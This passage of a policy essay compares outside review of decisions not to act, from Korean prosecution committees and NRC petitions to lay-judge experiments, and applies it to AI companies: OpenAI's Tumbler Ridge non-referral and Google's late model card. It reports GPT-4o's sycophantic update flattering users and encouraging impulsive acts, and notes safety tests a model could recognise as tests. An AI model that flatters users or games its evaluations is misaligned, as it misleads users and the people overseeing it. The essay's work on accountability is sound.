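South Korea's prosecution service introduced investigation deliberation committees in 2018 to increase public trust in how it handled controversial cases. The prosecutor general appointed a pool of outsiders, including lawyers, academics and journalists, and the service drew 15 of them by lot for each case. Many had legal training, so the committees were external but not strictly lay. A suspect, victim or complainant could ask for a committee, and a separate panel of ordinary citizens decided whether to grant the request. Prosecutors had to respect the committee's advice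 but could reject it.

The best-known request came from Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung. Prosecutors were investigating him over a 2015 merger of two Samsung companies that strengthened his control of the group, and suspected him of manipulating share prices and of accounting fraud. On 26 June 2020 the committee voted 10 to 3 to recommend that prosecutors stop the investigation and not indict him. Prosecutors had followed all eight of the committees' earlier recommendations, but on 1 September they indicted Lee and ten other people.

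The Seoul Central District Court acquitted him of every charge in February 2024. An appeal court upheld the acquittal a year later, and the Supreme Court made it final on 17 July 2025.

In this case the prosecutors charged Lee after the citizens had advised against it, whereas in the TEPCO case the citizens insisted on a trial that prosecutors had refused. If the recommendation had been binding, Lee would have avoided almost five years as a defendant, and a committee that met for a single day would have ended one of the largest financial investigations in the country's history.

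The acquittals suggest that the committee's advice was sound, but they don't prove it, any more than the TEPCO acquittals prove that prosecutors were right to drop that case. The courts excluded some of the prosecution's evidence because investigators had seized it improperly. A case that a committee reasonably thought strong in 2020 could still have failed for that reason. Still, three courts agreed that Lee should be acquitted, and prosecutors had charged him despite a clear warning from outsiders.

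Lee's case is also evidence that outsiders don't always want more action than insiders do. Procedure may explain the difference, since Lee's lawyers could argue his side before the committee, while Japanese law gives a suspect no right to address a commission. But few suspects have lawyers as good as his, and one case can't show how committees usually behave.

Other committees favoured charges. In January 2024 one voted 9 to 6 to recommend indicting Kim Kwang-ho, the Seoul police chief, for negligence over the 2022 crowd crush in Itaewon, which killed 159 people. Prosecutors had held the case for a year without deciding. They indicted him within days, and a court acquitted him that October. In September 2024 another committee voted 8 to 7 to recommend charging a pastor who had given the president's wife a Dior handbag. Prosecutors dropped the case about a week later. These examples are too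 few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a committee's advice can end a long delay and that prosecutors can ignore it.

### Petitions to the American nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States. Under section 2.206 of its rules, any person can ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence, or to take other enforcement action. A petitioner doesn't have to live near the plant or have suffered any harm. That makes the procedure a better model for AI than the English or German one, because the people a dangerous AI system puts at risk may never be identifiable as victims.

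A board of NRC managers and staff recommends whether to accept the petition for review. The director of the responsible office makes the decision, which the agency's commissioners can review. A director who refuses to act must explain why in writing.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that none of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 led to an order. This record is discouraging, but it does not prove that the NRC failed to consider petitions fairly. If the NRC granted 5 per cent of petitions in the long run, it would still have about a one in seven chance of granting none of 38. The figure also leaves out any informal results, such as a plant fixing a fault while a petition about it was pending.

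The auditors concluded that staff followed the agency's guidance, but that the guidance was unclear. For example, staff could reject a petition if a "proceeding" was already under way, but nobody had clearly defined that term. The auditors warned that staff might therefore wrongly accept or reject petitions. The NRC had also promised in 2003 to assess the process periodically, but neither its staff nor the auditors could find any formal assessment.

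Some petitioners complained of a conflict of interest because the staff who had made an NRC decision could also review a challenge to it. NRC staff answered that the process was a way to request enforcement, not an appeal. That answer doesn't resolve the conflict, because an inspector who has already judged a plant safe will find it hard to judge impartially a petition that calls it unsafe. England's scheme at least assigns the review to a different prosecutor.

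Petitions also take time. Some staff had spent more than 150 hours on a single one, and in one case the proposed decision came 56 days after the 120-day deadline. A petition may have to wait for another inquiry to finish. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission status report, the Commission accepted a concern in May 2024 about the misuse of money for dismantling a plant, then put it on hold until staff had finished their own review of the spending.

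### Why American courts seldom review a refusal

A petitioner who loses at the NRC usually gets no further. In the 1980s a group in Illinois alleged that the power company Commonwealth Edison had broken the rules for leak tests at three nuclear plants. These tests check whether the structure around a reactor would contain radioactive material in an accident. The NRC's director rejected the petition in February 1987, saying that the group had misread computer printouts and misunderstood the rules. The commissioners declined to review his decision, and a federal appeals court dismissed the group's case without deciding who was right about the tests.

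The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizens of Illinois v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989), a brief defending the NRC, notes that two other appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion. All three courts relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, the 1985 case that prisoners brought over lethal-injection drugs.

In *Heckler*, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, the main American law on challenges to federal agencies. The exception bars courts from reviewing decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". The Court held that it covers decisions for which a statute gives judges no meaningful standard to apply, and that judges should presume a refusal to enforce is one of them. Its main reasons were that agencies have expertise, that a refusal involves no coercion, and that it resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

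Congress can rebut the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court contrasted the drug law with a law on union elections, under which the labor secretary "shall" investigate a complaint and sue if he finds probable cause. Judges could review his refusal to sue because the law gave him no discretion. The drug law only authorised the FDA to investigate, and the Atomic Energy Act similarly says that the NRC "may" revoke a licence.

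The agencies' own statements and rules did not help the challengers. The prisoners pointed to a policy statement in which the FDA described itself as "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The Court dismissed the statement as vague and noted that the FDA had attached it to a rule it never adopted. It left open whether a properly adopted rule could bind an agency. The appeals courts in the nuclear cases thought one could, but they read the NRC's rules as setting technical standards for plants without specifying what the agency had to do when a plant violated them.

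The Court also left open whether judges could review two kinds of refusal. One is a refusal based only on the agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction, as when Ofcom concluded that it couldn't investigate Grok as a standalone tool. The other is a general policy so extreme that the agency has abdicated its duties. Justice William Brennan, who joined the majority, added refusals that violate constitutional rights and refusals made in return for a bribe. *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (Sunstein, 1985) sets out grounds on which courts could still strike down a failure to enforce.

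Justice Thurgood Marshall made the main objection. He argued that the comparison with prosecutors fails because criminal charges punish past acts, while people who petition a safety regulator are usually trying to prevent an injury. He wrote that asking an agency to make a nuclear plant operate safely is quite different from asking it to put somebody in jail. He also objected that the presumption would protect an agency that gave sham reasons or ignored the request.

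The FDA would have won even if judges had reviewed its refusal, as Marshall wanted. It had explained that it saved enforcement for serious dangers to public health or blatant fraud, and nobody had shown that this wasn't its real reason.

Brennan answered that hundreds of agencies make decisions of this kind every day, and that Congress can't have meant courts to review them all. That is a good argument about agencies in general, but Marshall had the better argument on matters of safety. Brennan's argument is a poor one for nuclear safety because the NRC received fewer than ten petitions a year in the period the auditors studied, and its director already had to write down his reasons. Judges could have checked whether those reasons were honest and relevant without trying to run the agency.

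The majority's more useful point was that even if agencies enforce the law too weakly, courts aren't necessarily the right body to correct them. It left that choice to Congress, which could pick another reviewer. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* notes that the Court has never made clear whether the executive's power not to enforce is unreviewable because it is absolute or for some narrower reason. If the problem is only that judges are badly suited to the task, a panel with technical staff might do it better.

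### Comparing the success rates

| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | Does the result bind? | How often it reverses inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' Right to Review, England and Wales | Victims | A second prosecutor | Yes, unless the law prevents a restart | Reviewers found 17% of challenged decisions wrong in 2022–23 |
| Procedure to compel prosecution, Germany | Victims, after a complaint to a senior prosecutor | Judges | Yes | Reportedly under 1% of court applications |
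| Investigation deliberation committees, South Korea | Suspects, victims, complainants or the prosecutor general | Outsiders drawn by lot from an appointed pool | No | Not known |
| 2.206 petitions, United States | Anyone | Officials of the NRC | Yes, if the NRC issues an order | No orders from 38 petitions, fiscal years 2013–16 |

The English and German figures in the table cover different stages of review, so they do not show that insiders review decisions better than judges do. Prosecutors in both countries use similar tests for charging, since a "realistic prospect of conviction" in England also means that conviction is more likely than not. But the English figure includes mistakes that a local manager corrected at the first stage. In Germany, senior prosecutors deal with the first complaints, and judges see only the cases that remain. The fairest comparison would be between the English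 scheme and both German stages together, but the research service gives no figure for the first German stage.

Japanese prosecutors charged 17 per cent of suspects whose cases were returned to them from 2010 to 2020, the same as the English rate, but the match means little because a commission had already objected in every Japanese case.

A review scheme that accepts requests with no reasons given will attract more weak cases than one that demands a detailed legal argument, which should lower its success rate. Even so, England's rate is much higher than Germany's. The most likely explanation is that an English reviewer reads the file whenever a victim asks, while a German court can reject an application because of how the victim wrote it.

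None of these rates measures how many missed cases remain. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were good, that the reviewer was too deferential or that the people with the best complaints never applied. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same files to different kinds of reviewer and compare their answers.

The English figure is still informative on its own. The reviewers were prosecutors who used the service's own test and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their colleagues' mistakes, and they found that about one in six challenged decisions was wrong. An AI company that has never asked a second team to reread its closed alerts has little basis for assuming that its own staff do better.

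## Experiments and surveys on how lay people judge technical and legal questions

A safety decision usually depends on both facts and values. Whether a monitoring system would catch a dangerous user is a factual question, while how many harmless users a company should report to catch one is a question of values. People chosen by lot are as entitled as any engineer to judge the values, but to judge the facts they have to follow technical evidence. Most experiments on whether lay people can do this concern court cases.

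### Citizens beside judges in Japan

In Japan's lay judge trials, six citizens and three professional judges decide guilt and sentence together, as *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials* explains. *A review of psychological studies on the saiban-in system conducted in Japan* (Fujita, 2020) found 193 works on these mixed panels.

Professional judges attend a pretrial stage where the lawyers discuss the evidence at length, and lay judges don't. Johnson and Vanoverbeke report that missing this stage puts lay judges at a disadvantage in deliberation. The disadvantage has little to do with legal skill, since anyone who hasn't seen a document can't tell whether a colleague's account of it leaves something out. Fujita studied this kind of imbalance in experiments on groups in which some members knew more about a case than others.

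Giving every member the same file would help, but groups also underuse the information they have. They tend to favour facts that all members know and opinions that members held before the discussion. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, found that training with a group exercise made groups discuss more information and rely less on their initial preferences.

Past decisions can also sway people. In *Experimental verification of the anchoring effect of a punishment reference histogram* (Watamura, Wakebe and Saeki, 2014), 80 undergraduates listened to a murder trial and chose a prison term. About half saw a chart of sentences in similar cases, with a peak at five to ten years, which was short for the crime. The others saw a chart without the peak. Those who saw the peak chose significantly shorter terms. In a second experiment, the chart influenced people more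 than a table of the same figures did.

People might resist this influence better if they gave their own view first. Saeki and Watamura (2018), in *The Impact of Previous Sentencing Trends on Lay Judges' Sentencing Decisions*, showed participants a video of a mock trial. About half gave their own sentence before seeing a chart of invented past sentences, and the rest gave theirs afterwards. Among the 94 people in the main analysis, the two groups differed significantly in one of their answers about punishment. The difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.10) when the analysis included people who had admitted to poor concentration or left several pages blank. Saeki and Watamura call the result unstable. Asking reviewers to write down a view first takes little effort, but the evidence that it works is weak.

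Johnson and Vanoverbeke cite this work as evidence that citizens give in to professional judges. It can't show that, because the participants answered questionnaires and never deliberated with a judge. Saeki and Watamura noted in an earlier conference paper, *The Impact of Sentencing Decisions about Similar Cases and Others' Opinion* (2014), that mock-trial research usually measures private decisions because experiments with deliberation are hard to run.

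Sentences from real trials are better evidence of conformity. From 2010 to 2013, mixed panels imposed 48 sentences harsher than the prosecutors had requested, compared with nine from 2014 to 2017. Johnson and Vanoverbeke attribute the drop to the judiciary. Appeal courts reduced many of the early sentences, and judges received manuals and a database of past sentences to guide their panels. The citizens change with every trial, so the judges presumably passed this guidance on to them during deliberation.

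In surveys, a large majority of former lay judges say they felt able to speak their minds. But some complain that the professional judges talked too much or steered the panel towards a conclusion already reached, and some felt they were only there as decoration. Others describe the professional judges as facilitators who brought the citizens back on track. These answers are compatible, since a lay judge can speak freely and still have no effect on the result.

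The way courts collect these opinions may make them too favourable. At a 2019 meeting at the Chiba District Court, eight former lay judges discussed how well citizens and judges worked together on sentencing. A presiding judge chaired the meeting, and two other judges attended. Few people would say at such a meeting that the judges had ignored them.

The people who serve are also a select group. According to the Supreme Court of Japan, courts excused 67.4 per cent of candidates in 2022. Johnson and Vanoverbeke report that only 23 per cent of candidates appeared at court in 2018.

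### What applies to the commissions

Japan's prosecution review commissions deliberate without judges, so no one present has a judge's authority to redirect the discussion. Professionals can still influence members from outside, through the legal adviser or the prosecutors' file, which in the Ozawa case contained a false report.

The effect of past decisions should also carry over, since Watamura's students saw only a chart. If an AI company told reviewers that it had closed 98 of its last 100 similar alerts, they would probably become more willing to close the next one, even if many of the 98 decisions had been wrong. It would be better to show reviewers the alert first and the company's record later.

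A commission's staggered terms also create a difference in status, because newcomers may defer to the members who are already halfway through their service.

Emotion could matter even more on a commission than in court, because a commission may hear from a bereaved applicant and never from the suspect. Keio University reports that mock lay judges who felt anger, disgust, fear or anxiety after a victim's statement were more likely to find the defendant guilty. Some may have been angry because they already thought he was guilty, so the feeling may not have caused the verdict.

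### Scientific and statistical evidence

In *Science in the Jury Box* (2011), Valerie Hans and colleagues tested whether jurors can follow scientific testimony by showing 480 people from an American jury pool a video of a mock trial. An expert testified about mitochondrial DNA, which the person who left it shares with many others. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well, though some misinterpreted it. Those with more education, and more courses in mathematics and science, did better.

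Lay people find it easier to follow an expert than to notice that the expert's study is bad. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written case in which an expert described his own research. Some read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw. Participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when something else could have explained the result or when the experimenter could have biased it.

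This is a serious problem for lay review of AI. A company might defend a release with a safety test that the model could recognise as a test, or with one graded by its own staff, who knew which answer they wanted. Lay reviewers could understand the whole report and still miss the flaw.

The traditional remedy is a second expert who criticises the first, but it may not work well. Lora Levett and Kovera tested it in a written trial in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, whether or not the original study was sound. A company with a weak case could exploit this by hiring an expert to disagree with a good critic. It seems more promising to give the reviewers their own adviser, who would explain what a sound test looks like, though these experiments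 did not test this.

There is stronger evidence for presenting numbers more clearly. In *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (2003), Samuel Lindsey, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 127 advanced law students and 27 professionals who would soon qualify as judges, all in Germany, to read criminal case files and work out the probability that the defendant had left a DNA trace. When the statistics were given as probabilities, 13 per cent of the professionals and under 1 per cent of the students answered correctly, compared with 68 and 44 per cent when the same statistics were given as counts of people. Participants also gave fewer guilty verdicts when they saw counts.

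The same change would help anyone who has to judge an AI company's alerts. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 99 per cent of dangerous users and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million users, the monitor would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous users and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about one flagged user in 100 would be dangerous, but many people who saw only the rates would conclude that a flagged user is almost certainly dangerous.

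The German lawyers made this kind of mistake despite their professional training. A fair comparison therefore measures lay reviewers against the people who would otherwise decide, who also make mistakes. On statistical questions, a well-briefed citizen may do better than a lawyer who has been poorly briefed.

### What citizens have decided about AI

Citizens' juries and deliberative polls recruit a varied group, give its members information and time to talk, and then record their opinions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports on two British juries of 18 people each, which both met for five days. The jurors weighed how accurate an AI system was against how well it could explain its decisions, for uses that included health care and recruitment. They preferred accuracy in health care, but in the other areas they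 thought explanations were at least as important.

This distinction is sensible, because a patient may care most about getting the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant may want to know what to change or challenge. But the jurors were judging values and did not have to establish how accurate any system was, so their success doesn't show that they could have checked a developer's test results.

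In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a survey, discussed the issues in small groups and answered the survey again. By the end, majorities thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.

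Neither exercise was binding. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped commission the two juries, used them in preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions but didn't have to, and Meta was free to ignore its forum. Both exercises also dealt with general policies before any particular dispute arose. A panel reviewing a decision not to act on a safety concern would face a company with a position to defend, and its members would know that a mistake could hurt somebody.

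Citizens' juries could still help such a panel by deciding in advance how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. The reviewers would then have a threshold to apply and would not have to set one while reading a frightening file.

### When the experts disagree

The case for leaving technical questions to experts is strongest when the experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree. They asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

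Before discussing the proposals in pairs, researchers agreed on which of two was better 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion did not help overall, since agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49 per cent afterwards. When a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 to 68 per cent with discussion, but these cases made up fewer than one in five of the comparisons after discussion.

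Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and the best AI model tested did so 60 per cent of the time. These pairs were unusually clear cases, and the percentages measure agreement with the first researcher, not whether anyone's preference was correct.

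The researchers also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. A reader who commented on a forum copy of *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, because misreading by one of the researchers caused 17 per cent of the disagreements. Confusing or ambiguous material caused another 11 per cent, and ignorance of earlier work 9 per cent.

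The most common cause of disagreement, at 23 per cent, was differing factual expectations, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. Lay people would have little to contribute there. But another 21 per cent came from differences over how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility. Technical training doesn't settle disagreements of that kind, and when experts disagree about how much danger the public should accept, they have no special claim to decide.

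Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers knew nothing. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer, and that each researcher finds it independently with probability *r*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)².

Agreement of 53 per cent then implies that each researcher is right about 62 per cent of the time. The majority view of 11 such people would be right 80 per cent of the time, so a panel can be much more accurate than its individual members.

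The number of votes required matters as much as the members' ability. If 11 people with the same accuracy decided whether a company should act, and action needed eight votes as it does on a Japanese commission, they would order it in 35 per cent of the cases that warranted it and 2 per cent of the cases that didn't. A simple majority would raise these figures to 80 and 20 per cent.

All the researchers in *TASTE* were specialists, so lay reviewers might do worse than 62 per cent on the same material. The calculation also assumes that members make mistakes independently. If all 11 read the same misleading report, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more members won't correct it.

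## Case reports of AI developers that did not act

AI developers rarely reveal how they decided not to act on a safety concern. The best-known case is OpenAI's decision not to report a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people. OpenAI has also explained why it released a ChatGPT update that had made some testers uneasy, and Google has explained why it launched a model before publishing its safety documentation.

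### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

Over several days in June 2025, a teenager in British Columbia described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged her account, and human reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the decision in a letter to the Canadian government after the shooting. Most of what we know about the debate inside OpenAI comes from the Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it.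 The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities.

A spokeswoman said that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came eight months later, so the managers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. But the police have more time to prevent an attack that is months away, so the standard was poor even if OpenAI applied it correctly. O'Leary's letter describes what was missing as "credible and imminent planning", which is narrower because a person can be dangerous without typing out a plan.

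Nobody has published the messages, so outsiders can't tell whether they met either version. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, didn't ask what they said because he wanted to avoid compromising the police investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users failed to catch. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared the account with the police.

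In the eight months between the ban and the attack, nobody outside OpenAI could object. Its reviewers work under confidentiality rules. Like the TEPCO engineers who calculated the height of a possible tsunami, the worried employees had told their managers and had no official way to raise their concerns with anyone else.

In this case, an outside panel that took three months to review the threat would still have finished in time, although nobody could have known that in June. OpenAI could also have made an urgent decision itself and had someone else check it later, which would address the objection that a panel can't meet within hours.

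### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February, and O'Leary wrote to them two days later. She said OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems are.

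The letter says OpenAI had been changing its referral rules "over the past several months". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before 10 February, it may have failed to reopen a closed file that met its new standard. A company that lowers its threshold should reread at least the most serious cases it closed under the old one.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter to the town saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The Next Web points out that the letter didn't mention the employees who had wanted to alert them. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). He had already asked for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities.

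Five days after the date on Altman's letter, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the process in more detail. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the risk. If conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. An earlier description, reported by Gizmodo, had said only that the company could notify them.

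This is a firmer promise, but OpenAI still decides what counts as imminent and credible, and it can change the policy at any time. The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, called the new arrangement "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger". The criticism is fair, although acting faster might have saved lives in Tumbler Ridge.

A user who thinks OpenAI wrongly banned him can appeal, but the people he might attack have no similar way to challenge a decision not to act. Appeals can therefore correct some false alarms but not missed cases.

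### What the lawsuits allege

The mother of a badly injured 12-year-old girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. In April, families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Bond reports that another 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in a federal court in San Francisco on 2 September. That brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

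The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat "against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). If so, the investigators thought the case met at least part of the company's standard, and somebody else disagreed.

The September complaints add the allegation that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. This legal phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but can't confirm it from personal knowledge.

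Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said the investigators and legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations played no part. Bond's report doesn't quote him on whether the investigators recommended a referral or who made the final decision.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the suit alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The lawsuits allege that someone senior rejected a recommendation from safety staff, but they differ somewhat on who. They may share a source, in which case their agreement adds little evidence beyond the newspaper's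 report.

It matters who overruled the staff, because outsiders have some reason to defer to the company's lawyers and investigators but none to defer to its public relations team.

Internal emails could settle the matter, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain them. However, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that on 18 September OpenAI was asking the court in San Francisco to dismiss the cases. The company argued that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and where a court could more easily compel evidence. The argument is reasonable for the shooting itself and for what the police, schools and doctors knew. It is much weaker for the decision of June 2025, since the people who made it and their records are presumably at OpenAI.

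Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The order could help the public more than the damages, because it would apply to OpenAI's future decisions.

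### The case for restraint

OpenAI had respectable reasons to set a high threshold for referring users to the police. Hundreds of millions of people use its products, and many of them write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel. A referral can bring police to someone's door over words they thought were private. If the person is in a mental health crisis, the visit may be dangerous. Referrals may also discourage people who have violent thoughts and want help from talking about them.

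A referral to law enforcement can lead to a user's detention. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, relays a report of a recent case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the detention of a man who was never going to carry out the attacks.

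Police in Florida also received only the user's half of the conversation, in a case that turned out better for OpenAI. The company reported a 25-year-old man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Officers visited the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage. The police could question a possible victim in this case, but there may be nobody to question when a user describes shooting strangers. ChatGPT's replies then matter more, because they could show whether the user was planning an attack or writing a story.

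OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. It hasn't said how many led to arrests, how many users it considered referring but didn't, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to particular figures. The most useful figure would be the number of cases that reached the deeper investigation and ended without a referral.

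The volume of reports alone isn't a good excuse for not acting. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Per month, that is roughly 300 times as many as its police referrals that summer. But software can match a known abuse image automatically, while a person has to read a conversation about guns and judge what the user means.

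Companies also have options between staying silent and calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Such an alert exposes the user to much less than a police investigation does, but it wouldn't help if the accounts weren't linked or the user was an adult.

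Other developers face the same choice with less public guidance. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. One concerned a user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A company should take threats against strangers as seriously as threats against its own executives, which it has an obvious reason to take seriously.

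These are good reasons to refer few users to the police, but weaker reasons to let the company decide alone, because an outside reviewer could read a file in confidence without sending anyone to the user's home. The reviewer would be a stranger reading private messages, but OpenAI's staff would already have read them.

### The update that felt slightly off

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are partly about who made the decision. OpenAI has described its reasoning about GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and admitted that it was wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

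According to that account, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

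It therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease. It went with the numbers and later called this "the wrong call".

The numbers made the update look more successful than it was, because a trial that measures whether people like a model's answers will tend to favour flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra signal in training, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

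An outside reviewer might well have made the same mistake. Testers' sense that a model is "slightly off" is a weak reason to stop a release when every measurement is favourable, and lay reviewers in particular might have missed the flaw in the trial. But waiting would have done very little harm, since the old version worked and OpenAI could have spent another week or two finding out what was bothering its testers. OpenAI has since promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

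Nobody outside OpenAI could object before the release, because the company considered the update minor and didn't announce it in advance. Afterwards, millions of people could see the problem. They posted examples, and within days OpenAI had restored the old version. This outside check was quick and effective, but it depended on the fault appearing in ordinary conversations and on OpenAI being able to undo the release.

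OpenAI's account leaves out who made the final decision and whether any testers argued for a delay. It is still good evidence, since companies don't often volunteer that they overrode their own staff and were wrong.

A safety idea can also lapse without anyone clearly rejecting it. In March 2025, the month before the update, OpenAI and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published worrying findings about people who used ChatGPT heavily. An article on the MIT Media Lab's site reports that safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. According to three employees, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't take up the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

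The criticism of the study may have been correct, but it was a poor reason to drop the idea of break reminders. A reminder is easy to add and remove, so adding one requires much less evidence than claiming that chatbots make people ill. A reviewer would also have had trouble finding a decision to review, because it is unclear whether anyone decided against the reminders.

### Google's late model card

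Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety testing. Google published a short card on 16 April and a more detailed one at the end of the month. By then it had made the model available to users of its free service.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, gave Google's explanation to the news site TechCrunch in early April. She said that the release was experimental, meant to collect feedback and improve the model before making it generally available. She also said that Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

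This makes some sense, because a card written in March might have described a model that had changed by May. Nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone, but people who used the experimental version were exposed to whatever risks it had. If Google had finished its safety tests, it could have published a short, dated summary on the day of the release and updated it later.

A company that defines its own categories can postpone a disclosure without formally refusing to make it. Google decided what counted as "experimental", and that label determined when the public would see the test results. OpenAI had similar freedom over the German wiki episode.

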